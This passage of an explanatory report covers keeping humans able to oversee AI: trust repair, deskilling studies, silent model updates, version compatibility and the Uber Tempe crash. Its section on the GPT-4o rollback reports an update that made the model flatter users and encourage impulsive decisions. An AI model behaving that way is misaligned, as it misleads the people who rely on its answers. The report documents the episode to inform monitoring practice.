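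General AI training is easier to organise but doesn't fully protect people from a model's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. All the physicians had this training, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

People who commit to an answer may then defend it even when the AI is right. How much this matters depends on the type of case. The scan team's AI is correct on 95% of ordinary scans and 60% of scans taken after brain surgery. Suppose a clinician working alone is correct on 85% of both types, with mistakes unrelated to the AI's.

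| | Ordinary scans | Scans after brain surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician and AI disagree | 18.5% of cases | 43% of cases |
| The AI is right when they disagree | 77% | 21% |
| The clinician is right when they disagree | 23% | 79% |

When the AI disagrees, a clinician who always kept their first answer would usually be wrong about ordinary scans and right about post-surgery scans. Answering before seeing the AI's answer therefore helps clinicians find the scans that need a second look, but doesn't reliably settle which answer is right. It works best if the department also tells clinicians how often the AI has been right about each kind of scan.

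### Repairing trust after a failure

Suppose the AI misses an obvious bleed and the clinicians stop believing its ratings. In Guo and Yang's model of trust, if one failure cut a clinician's trust from 0.80 to 0.70, restoring it would take 12 successes in a row. If the missed bleed was on a post-surgery scan and the 12 successes were on ordinary scans, the clinician's trust would recover without any evidence that the AI had stopped missing bleeds on post-surgery scans.

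Apologies and promises have the same defect and may not work anyway. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, found that apologies, promises and explanations did not fully restore people's view of a robot after repeated failures, and that denials did worst. A manager would do better to find out why the AI failed, tell staff which cases are affected, and show them its record on the rest. Trust in its post-surgery ratings should then stay low until someone has tested a fix.

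McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, offer a framework for doing this continuously. They divide a team's work into performance episodes, each with a goal and some feedback at the end. What happens in one episode affects the next. For the scan team, an episode could be a week:

| Part of CHAI-T | Scan team example |
|---|---|
| Inputs: the people, the technology and the setting | Two new clinicians, an AI that is weak on post-surgery scans, a busy week |
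| Team processes: planning, monitoring, coordinating | Clinicians go through last week's missed bleeds together |
| Trust | How often clinicians expect the AI to be right about each kind of scan |
| Outputs | Bleeds found, and how long patients waited |

At the end of the week, the team compares the trust row with the AI's record and decides what to change before the next week starts.

The CHAI-T framework is untested, and it gives managers little help in choosing what to change. Researchers have identified more than 470 factors that may affect trust in AI, and CHAI-T leaves each team to work out which ones matter. It also suggests that teams may have less need to monitor the AI closely as they mature. That seems risky as general advice, since people tend to let checks lapse over time anyway.

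### Learning one partner's habits

Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that people who work with opaque AI should see themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with dogs, instead of as users of a tool. A handler can't see how a dog reaches its decisions but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Training also shapes how an animal carries out an order. When told to fetch, a hunting retriever runs straight for the object, while a guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe.

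On this model, a handler would stay with one AI system through its whole life:

- During training, the handler sees what data it learns from and what mistakes it makes, and tries to trick or break it.
- In use, the handler judges whether the situation is one that the AI can manage, and holds it back if not.
- Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find out what went wrong and has a say in any retraining.

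A hospital that buys a finished product can't involve its clinicians in training the AI, but it can involve them in testing it and setting it up. Similarly, Penda's staff tried to break the tool before launch, and clinicians' complaints led to changes in its instructions. For example, it stopped calling for diagnostic tests that the clinics didn't offer.

Wood admits the comparison has limits. A fault in one AI can appear in many machines at once, whereas a frightened dog affects only its own unit. People can also become too attached to machines. One soldier reportedly ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software and treating the machine that carries it as expendable.

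The proposal is a philosophical sketch written mainly for the military, and its weakest point is its reliance on a handler's "gut feelings". A dog handler sees at once when the dog runs the wrong way, but a clinician may never hear about a bleed that the AI rated routine, and could use the system for years and learn little about its mistakes. Familiarity is useful only if the team also reports those mistakes back, and a handler's instincts, like anyone else's, need to be tested with seeded errors.

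### The practice that automation takes away

Coaching and feedback depend on people still being able to do the task well enough to recognise a mistake. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to weaken that ability. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator then gets little practice but has to handle situations that are often harder than the old routine work. Someone who rarely has to act therefore needs more training than before.

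Bainbridge also noticed that early automated plants benefited from supervisors who had learned the work by doing it by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. The same problem may now apply to AI. A radiologist who has read scans unaided for 20 years can supervise a detection tool in ways that one who trained with the tool may not be able to.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

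The most cited evidence that AI weakens existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such an AI in late 2021. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months after. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

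The study compared two periods, and something other than the AI may have changed between them. The later group of patients included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so this difference can't explain the fall, but unrecorded differences might. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, did not fall.

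Three months is also very little time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to forget how to find an adenoma, so a change of habit seems more likely. In a separate study, people's eyes moved around the image less when an AI was marking it, which suggests they were waiting for the marks instead of searching. If that habit carried over to examinations without the AI, doctors would find fewer adenomas even though they still had the skill.

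A later Norwegian trial fits this explanation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. It measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before the AI | With the AI | After giving it up |
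|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. The trial would probably have shown a loss among the experienced doctors as large as the Polish doctors' apparent loss, although the two studies measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary.

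The trial offers limited reassurance that doctors keep their skills after they stop using the AI. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little for their own skills to decline. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and ordinary improvement over two years could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after they stopped using the AI. A measure that ignores small polyps would also miss a decline in finding them.

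Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling could make an AI look better in trials than it is. They make this point in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, replying to letters about the Polish study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). If doctors found adenomas in 30% of examinations with the AI, it would add 7.6 points to the 22.4% they now find without it, but only 1.6 points to the 28.4% they found before it arrived. Deployers should therefore measure how people perform before launch, because they can't do so later.

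### People who learn with AI help

Beginners face a different risk, that of never acquiring the skill. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Europe's transplant society, uses the term "never-skilling" for this risk to clinicians who rely on AI before they have mastered the basics.

The evidence here is stronger because it includes a randomised trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), in which software developers learned a programming library that was new to them. The 52 developers, mostly junior, each completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz (InfoQ, 2026). *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills* reports that those who had an AI assistant for the tasks averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand. The AI group finished about two minutes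 sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group was also worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, which are the skills a person needs to supervise an AI that writes code.

How much developers learned with the AI varied with how they used it. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The developers chose how to use it, so the keenest may have asked the most questions and would have scored well anyway. The trial also covered only the first encounter with one library and did not measure what people would remember a month later.

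Two other studies suggest the same, with similar doubts about cause and effect. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles, with AI help available only in the middle of the experiment. People asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone, though people who struggle with puzzles presumably also ask for more help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. A practice pattern that suggests AI use was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to elite contest teams. This may be because contests that ban AI select people who use it to practise more, not less.

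Some learners may even benefit from training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with a detection AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained without it. The study is weak evidence because it included only six doctors and wasn't randomised, but it is plausible that a tool that points out what a beginner has overlooked teaches more than one that does the whole task.

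An employer's own records will rarely show whether people who work with an AI are gaining skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that usage data are much better at showing when people apply skills they already have than when they form new ones. Two junior developers can deliver equally good code with an AI even if only one of them could find a bug the AI missed. To learn which one could, a manager has to test them both without the AI.

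### Working without the AI on purpose

The remedy experts propose most often is switching the AI off from time to time. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and HAIF includes whole cycles in which people work without it. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule such practice and to report performance with and without the AI separately. Kourounis and colleagues and Vaishya and Vaish recommend something similar. These are all proposals, and none of the studies above compared people who practised without the AI with people who didn't.

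Doctors who practise without the AI on real patients can also miss disease that it would have helped them find. In a review of 44 colonoscopy trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. At those rates, a doctor who does 50 examinations a year without the AI would find adenomas in about four fewer patients. Some hospitals see no such benefit from the AI, so unaided practice there carries little added risk for patients.

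The scan team can avoid most of this drawback by hiding the AI's rating until the clinician has recorded one. The clinician gets the practice, the patient still gets the AI's opinion, and the department gets a record of how well clinicians read scans unaided. If this takes too long for every scan, the team could do it for one in ten. Hiding the AI's opinion at first is harder in colonoscopy, because a second look means moving the camera back.

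The records will show a decline only if there are enough of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need about 825 unaided examinations before and another 825 after. One doctor doing 50 a year would take more than 16 years to complete the second set, while a group of 20 working at the same rate would take ten months. As with seeded errors, it makes sense to measure the group and use individual results mainly for coaching.

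Simulation suits events that are too rare or dangerous to practise on real cases. A clinician can work through a dozen scans with misleading AI ratings in one afternoon, whereas seeing that many in normal work could take months. The department can also repeat the exercise with the AI switched off. Airlines rely on this kind of training, and under US aviation guidance, operators should keep pilots' manual flying skills in use. The main weakness, as Bainbridge pointed out, is that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general ways of investigating a problem as well as responses to known ones.

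The third option is rotation, in which staff spend some weeks in a post that uses the AI and some in one that doesn't, or move between supervising the AI and doing the work themselves. The Norwegian trial resembled a very slow rotation, and its doctors performed about as well without the AI after months of using it as they had before. That is mildly encouraging, but the trial had no group that used the AI continuously, so it doesn't show that the break helped. A few days without the AI might be enough to reverse the Polish decline if it was a change of habit, but if people forget their skills, they will need longer and more regular periods without the AI.

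For beginners, the order in which they work alone and with the AI matters more than how much they use it. A junior clinician could read a few hundred scans alone, then use the AI to check their ratings, and only later see its rating before making their own. A software team could let new developers ask the AI to explain code but not to write it until they can debug the project themselves. The developer trial supports this rule only indirectly, because it compared learning with and without AI and did not assign people to different ways of using it.

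### Skills that nobody needs to keep

Keeping up a skill that a machine performs better can be a waste of time. Accountants no longer add long columns of figures by hand, and few people regret it. Van de Sande and colleagues call this "skill reallocation". If an AI reliably spots polyps, a doctor can pay more attention to cleaning and exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. On that view, a worse score without the AI is a problem only if the doctor will have to work without it or notice its mistakes.

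The value of practicing for outages depends on how often they happen. Suppose the hospital sees 20 bleeds a week and its AI is unavailable 1% of the time, so about ten bleeds a year arrive during an outage. If clinicians miss 5% of these when they are in practice and 25% when they are not, regular practice prevents about two missed bleeds a year, which probably justifies it. If the AI is unavailable only 0.01% of the time, practice prevents one missed bleed in about 50 years, and the hospital could save more patients by spending the time on something else. A second AI from another provider might cover outages better than a person can.

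An AI that is running but wrong is the harder case, because somebody has to notice. Here the need for the skill depends on what else would reveal the mistake and how quickly:

| Skill | What else would reveal the AI's mistake | Time to get help | Who should keep the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a programming library's commands | Automated tests, usually within minutes | Minutes | Nobody in particular |
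| Reading and debugging code | Often nothing until customers are affected | Hours | Everyone who approves changes |
| Drafting a standard contract | A senior lawyer's review | Days | Enough juniors to supply the next senior lawyers |
| Seeing a bleed on a head scan | Often nothing until the patient gets worse | Minutes | Somebody on every shift |

A second AI helps less here than during an outage. If two AIs disagree about a scan, a clinician who can't read it has no basis for choosing between them. The hospital could treat the patient as urgent whenever either AI flags the scan, but false alarms would add up, and both AIs may still miss the same unusual bleed.

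There is a good case for letting people lose a skill when other checks reveal mistakes quickly, there is time to call someone who still has the skill, and no other skill that people need depends on it. The case gets stronger as the AI improves, but a low error rate alone is not enough. An AI that makes one mistake in 10,000 scans may make most of its mistakes on one type of patient, and only a person or a test that covers that type would reveal this.

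A deployer also has to make the decision while it can still be reversed. A clinician who is out of practice can probably recover quickly, as the Norwegian doctors' results suggest, but a hospital whose last experienced unaided readers have retired would have to rebuild the skill without anyone to teach it.

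## When the AI itself is updated

Staff who have kept their skills still need to know which of the AI's answers to check. They learn this by working with one version of the AI, which the provider may replace overnight. The new version can be more accurate overall and still make the team's results worse if it makes mistakes on the kinds of answers staff have stopped checking.

### How a better model can make a team worse

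Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will be readmitted soon after discharge. Over a year, the doctor learns that its predictions for elderly patients are safe to follow. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting those predictions.

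Researchers tested the effect of an AI update with an online game in which players labelled objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Working out the answer without the AI was always accurate but earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything also earned nothing on average, and players made money only by learning which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players got an updated AI that was right 85% of the time. They earned more if its errors were a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares. If the update introduced errors on other objects, they earned less than players who kept the old AI, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

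Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose a team handles 1,000 cases. The old version is right on 900, and users have learned to check the other 100. The new version is right on 940:

| | Old version right | Old version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version right | 860 | 80 | 940 |
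| New version wrong | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Compatibility is 860/900, or 95.6%. If users keep checking the same 100 cases and catch every error in them, the team falls from 100% correct to 96%, because nobody checks the 40 new errors. Of those 100 checks, 80 are now unnecessary. Users who learned where the updated AI makes errors could get back to 100% with 60 checks.

The result depends heavily on how well users checked the AI's answers. A team that accepted everything would improve from 90% to 94%. If users catch half of the errors in the cases they check, 50 errors get through both before and after the update. Incompatible updates therefore do the most harm to teams that knew the old version's weaknesses well.

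Ordinary training does little to prevent the problem. When Bansal and colleagues retrained simple prediction models on 5,000 examples instead of 200, the new models were more accurate, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. Adding a penalty for new errors raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) has the same aim for image classifiers and warns that protecting old answers can make a model worse at categories added later. Whoever trains the model can apply these remedies, but that is seldom the deployer.

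### New errors in language models

Researchers now use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The share of negative flips among the cases the old version got right is one minus the compatibility score. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for these flips in five updates that raised the average accuracy of small open models. On one set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 43 and 125, and their successors failed on 10 to 17 of those. They also tried to predict which answers would flip, using signals such as the new model's confidence, but the best predictor varied with the task and the update.

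In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave two pairs of models 2,000 exam questions and asked each question ten times to separate real changes from random variation.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average accuracy | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| Questions answered reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions answered reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Subject that got worse | Physics | Law |

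A law firm that moved to Qwen 3 for its higher average score could have ended up with worse answers about law. The losses are less certain than the gains because, in a further test, chance could explain the number of questions on which Qwen got worse.

All these models were small, and the ones Cacioli tested got more than half of the questions wrong, which left many answers that could change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A new version that errs once in 1,000 cases can introduce at most one new error per 1,000, so the problem shrinks as models master a task. It is likely to persist on the harder work that people hand over as models improve. A new version can also change its format, its tone or what it refuses to do without getting more answers wrong.

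### Announced updates, silent updates and drift

An announced update comes with a date and usually some notes, so a team can prepare for it. A silent update changes the AI's behaviour without notice. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) count changes to safety filters, hidden instructions and the routing of requests as silent updates, as well as changes to the model itself. They found that customers who asked DeepSeek for "deepseek-chat" got ten successive releases under that name in 19 months. DeepSeek listed these in its release notes, but customers who didn't read the notes would have seen only the same name.

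Some changes don't appear in any release notes. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words. They inferred 37 changes from sudden shifts in these probabilities, none in OpenAI's 19 models. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. But it costs about 14 cents a year per model, so a deployer could easily use it to flag possible changes.

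Updates can have large effects on an AI's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name was the same.

An AI's performance can drift without an update. The scan team's AI is right 91.5% of the time overall because only a tenth of its scans are post-surgery scans, which it often gets wrong. If the hospital opens a neurosurgery unit and that share rises to 30%, accuracy falls to 84.5%, although the AI treats every scan as before. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings gave the real example of Cruise, which took its self-driving cars to San Francisco without training them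 enough on articulated buses.

Ordinary software monitoring misses both silent updates and drift because the system still responds on time and reports no fault. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a travel assistant that was told to recommend non-stop flights first but occasionally failed to after a silent update. To find the cause of a decline like this, a team can rerun a saved set of cases. If the answers have changed by more than the usual random variation, the provider has probably changed something. Otherwise, the incoming cases or the AI's users are more likely to have changed.

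### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

- On Thursday, April 24, the company began the rollout, and it finished the next day.
- By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage.
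- On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tested the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. None of the launch tests measured flattery. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

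Users' approval was an especially poor test here because people tend to like being agreed with. A deployer that tracked only how often staff accepted the AI's answers might have recorded an improvement. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so teams using ChatGPT had little reason to watch for a change. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations, and block a launch over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

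### Management of change for models

Management of change means reviewing, testing and recording a change before it takes effect. A team can handle a new model version the same way it handles a revised protocol, with a trial, a start date and a way to return to the previous version.

To choose when to switch versions, the team has to pin one, which means requesting a specific dated release instead of a general name that always points to the newest. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered versioned names, but only five documented one that a customer could pin. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one described in its safety tests. A pinned version can also malfunction. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites faults at Anthropic in August 2025 that affected Claude Sonnet 4, including one that misrouted up to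 16% of requests.

Chishti and colleagues want deployers to write down what the AI must do, group test cases by type of risk, and block any update that fails in any group. For a coding assistant, the rules might require 95% of database code to pass its tests, every data file to have the right format, and no security violations. They tried this by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Login and database code stayed fairly stable, but structured output varied. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answer in extra data. A person would hardly notice the extra data, but it could stop a program that reads the file. The trial was too small to show how often such problems occur.

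The test cases should come from the team's own work, with extra examples of rare and dangerous types. In the 1,000-case example, testing 66 randomly chosen cases that the old version got right would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the new errors. This assumes that the sample is representative of the cases where the new errors could occur. If the errors all occur on scans from one old machine, a test set with no scans from that machine would miss them.

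Each case also needs more than one run. Cacioli found that a single run missed 42% of the questions on which Llama had reliably changed, and that a quarter of the changes it flagged were probably noise. Three runs per question were enough for good reliability. Comparing the old version with itself first is sensible, since language models can give different answers to the same question.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how much an update changes decisions:

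drift between versions = cases in which the two versions choose different outcomes / all cases

If the AI in the 1,000-case example sorts scans into two lists, its two versions disagree on 40 + 80 = 120 scans, or 12%, although accuracy rose by only four points. This disagreement rate works when the AI chooses between lists, but it does not detect changes in the content of a written report.

After these tests, the team can run the new version alongside the old one on live cases, with staff seeing only the old version's answers. A second reader needs to judge only the 120 scans on which the versions disagree. When both versions put a scan on the same list, they are both right or both wrong, so those scans can't affect which version is more accurate, though some may reveal errors that the versions share if checked. A silent trial also can't show how clinicians will react to the new version.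 *AI Assurance* warns against changing the model and its instructions together, because the team then can't tell which change caused a problem.

Before the switch, users need to know where the new version is worse, which a provider's notes about average improvement won't show. The scan team's notice could state that the new version finds more small bleeds but is less reliable on scans from the older machine, and include ten examples. This should help people relearn faster than from experience alone, though Bansal and colleagues suggested such explanations but didn't test them.

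The team can also temporarily move the task down one autonomy tier, so that people review every output instead of a sample. But if a new version arrives every two months and each gets two weeks of full review, the team will be reviewing every output for nearly a quarter of the year. It makes more sense to limit full review to the types of case on which the two versions disagreed, and to keep sampling the rest.

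Finally, the team should decide in advance what would make it go back to the old version and who can order this. A rollback is also an update, and it gets riskier as users learn to trust the new version. In the 1,000-case example, the old version is right on only 860 of the 940 cases that the new one gets right, so the rollback's compatibility is 91.5%, lower than the original update's. Users who had learned to trust the new version on the other 80 cases would now accept the old version's mistakes.

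Keeping both versions and sending only risky cases to the old one is hard to do well. When Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of cases to the old model, only one of the three updates they describe clearly gained, by 1.8 points. The benefit was limited because the old model got some cases wrong that the new one would have got right.

### Change plans approved in advance

McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that, in the United States, makers of medical devices generally have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again when a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If every improvement needed a new application, makers would have a reason to leave a flawed model in use.

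A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain changes before the maker has made them. The agency first finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued it again in August 2025. According to StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, a plan has three parts. For the scan team's AI, they might look like this:

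| Part of the plan | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the AI on images from new models of scanner |
| Modification protocol | Test each version on 2,000 stored scans, and release it only if it misses no more bleeds than the last one, overall or on any type of scan |
| Impact assessment | The new version might do worse on older scanners, so the maker tests those separately |

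The maker could then release such a version without a new application. A change outside the plan, such as using the AI on children, would still need FDA review. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance is not legally binding.

Other deployers would benefit from setting the pass mark before anyone has seen the new version, when nobody is yet keen to release it. The method suits a narrow product better than a general language model, whose next version may change thousands of behaviours that nobody listed. A plan also can't show that a particular hospital's clinicians have learned where the new version fails, so the hospital still needs its own tests and notices.

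### Monitoring in health care

Health care has discussed monitoring AI after launch more than most fields have, but practice is much less developed. Some researchers call this monitoring "algorithmovigilance". *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews published up to February 2026. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring but offered no standard methods, no agreed thresholds for action and little evidence from systems in routine use. Many of them probably drew on the same sources, so their agreement is weaker support for monitoring than it looks.

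The need for it is easier to demonstrate. El Arab and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting sepsis that hospitals had widely adopted. The evaluation found that the model missed many cases and could burden staff with alerts.

A hospital can monitor its AI without waiting for national standards. The scan team already has a chart that raises an alarm when clinicians miss too many planted errors, and it can keep a similar one for the AI's mistakes. It then has to decide how to respond to an alarm. For example, the shift lead could rerun the saved cases the same day, and a second reader could take over the affected type of scan until someone finds the cause.

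### When versions change faster than evidence accumulates

Under Bara's rules, a task needs 32 weeks to reach the highest autonomy tier, and many model versions are out of date before then. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Among the models Sheng and Lu tested, Llama 3.1 followed Llama 3 after three months, and Gemma 2 followed Gemma 1.1 after two. If every new version had to restart at the lowest tier, a team that always used the newest version would never reach the highest tier.

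Pinning gives a team more time, because providers usually keep a version running after they replace it. Cohere withdrew a model from March 2024 after about 18 months, and Amazon kept offering it for another 11 months. A team that spent 32 weeks testing such a model would have at least ten months left to use what it learned. But it would spend those months using an older model, which may make more mistakes than the newer one. Skipping every second version is a reasonable compromise for low-volume work, where evidence accumulates slowly.

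But a team spends most of the 32 weeks waiting for cases to arrive. If it has saved its past cases with confirmed answers, it can test a new version on all of them in a day. Three thousand saved cases without an error would support an error rate below about 0.1%, just as 3,000 new ones would, as long as current cases still resemble the saved ones.

Even cases without confirmed answers can help a team check an update. Suppose the old version made no errors in 500 carefully checked cases, so its error rate is probably below 0.6%. The team then runs both versions on 1,000 recent cases that nobody has reviewed, and they choose the same outcome every time. The true rate of disagreement is probably below 0.3%, so the new version's error rate is probably below 0.9%. If the versions disagree on some cases, people can review those.

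Other evidence carries over less well:

| Evidence from the old version | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Saved cases with confirmed answers | Yes, if the incoming work is similar |
| The AI's measured error rate | Only through a direct comparison of the two versions |
| The list of the AI's weak spots | As a list of things to test |
| How often reviewers catch errors | Partly, since the new version's errors may look different |
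| Users' sense of when to trust the AI | Only where the two versions behave alike |

The weak spots in one provider's update are a poor guide to those in another's. Cacioli found almost no relationship between the questions that changed for Llama and those that changed for Qwen.

Rerunning old cases works best when the AI gives one answer to a fixed input. It works poorly for a customer service agent, because a customer would have replied differently to a different first message, and the saved conversation doesn't include that reply. Simulated customers can supply some of the missing replies, but the team still needs to check real conversations more closely for a while.

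The length of that period should depend on the number of cases checked, as with promotion generally. A call centre that checks 150 conversations a week could have checked 300 after two weeks. If it finds no errors in them, it can rule out an error rate much above 1%.

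## Learning from accidents and near misses

Even a team that checks every new version carefully will miss some problems until they cause harm, or nearly do. A near miss is an event that could have hurt someone but didn't. Suppose the AI rates a scan with a bleed as routine, the clinician skips the hourly check, and a worried emergency doctor happens to telephone in time. The scan team can learn from this in six steps:

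1. Someone notices that the patient nearly came to harm, although the outcome was good.
2. That person reports it to somebody who can act on it.
3. The department saves the scan, the AI's rating and version, the length of the list and the staffing that day, before any of these are lost.
4. An investigator finds out why the AI was wrong and why nobody did the check.
5. The department changes whatever allowed both failures.
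6. It tests the change, for example by planting similar scans.

An organisation can do all of this after a death despite having overlooked the warning signs for months, as Uber did with its self-driving cars.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise the automated system and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

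- About 6 seconds before impact, Vasquez looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.
- With 5.6 seconds left, the system detected Herzberg. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. After each change it ignored where she had been before, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk.
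- With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold off hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over.
- With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm, according to Streetsblog (2019). It still did not brake hard, because it could no longer prevent the crash and Uber had not designed it to brake only to soften one.
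- With 0.02 seconds left, Vasquez began to steer. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic braking, which Uber had switched off during testing because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. With Volvo's braking on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

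Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made logging easier, so Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. But the second person could also watch the road, and their presence probably discouraged the operator from distractions such as watching television. The NTSB found that the change put more demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard.

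Uber had few safeguards against automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. A camera filmed each operator, but managers seldom watched the video, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. It seems to have treated these cases as individual misconduct, although they were also evidence that the job made people look away.

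Vasquez was not among the 18. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had won an award for her performance in late 2017. Earlier on the same trip, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident.

### Why the inquiry should not end with the operator

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing causes that it attributed to Uber's inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

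Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

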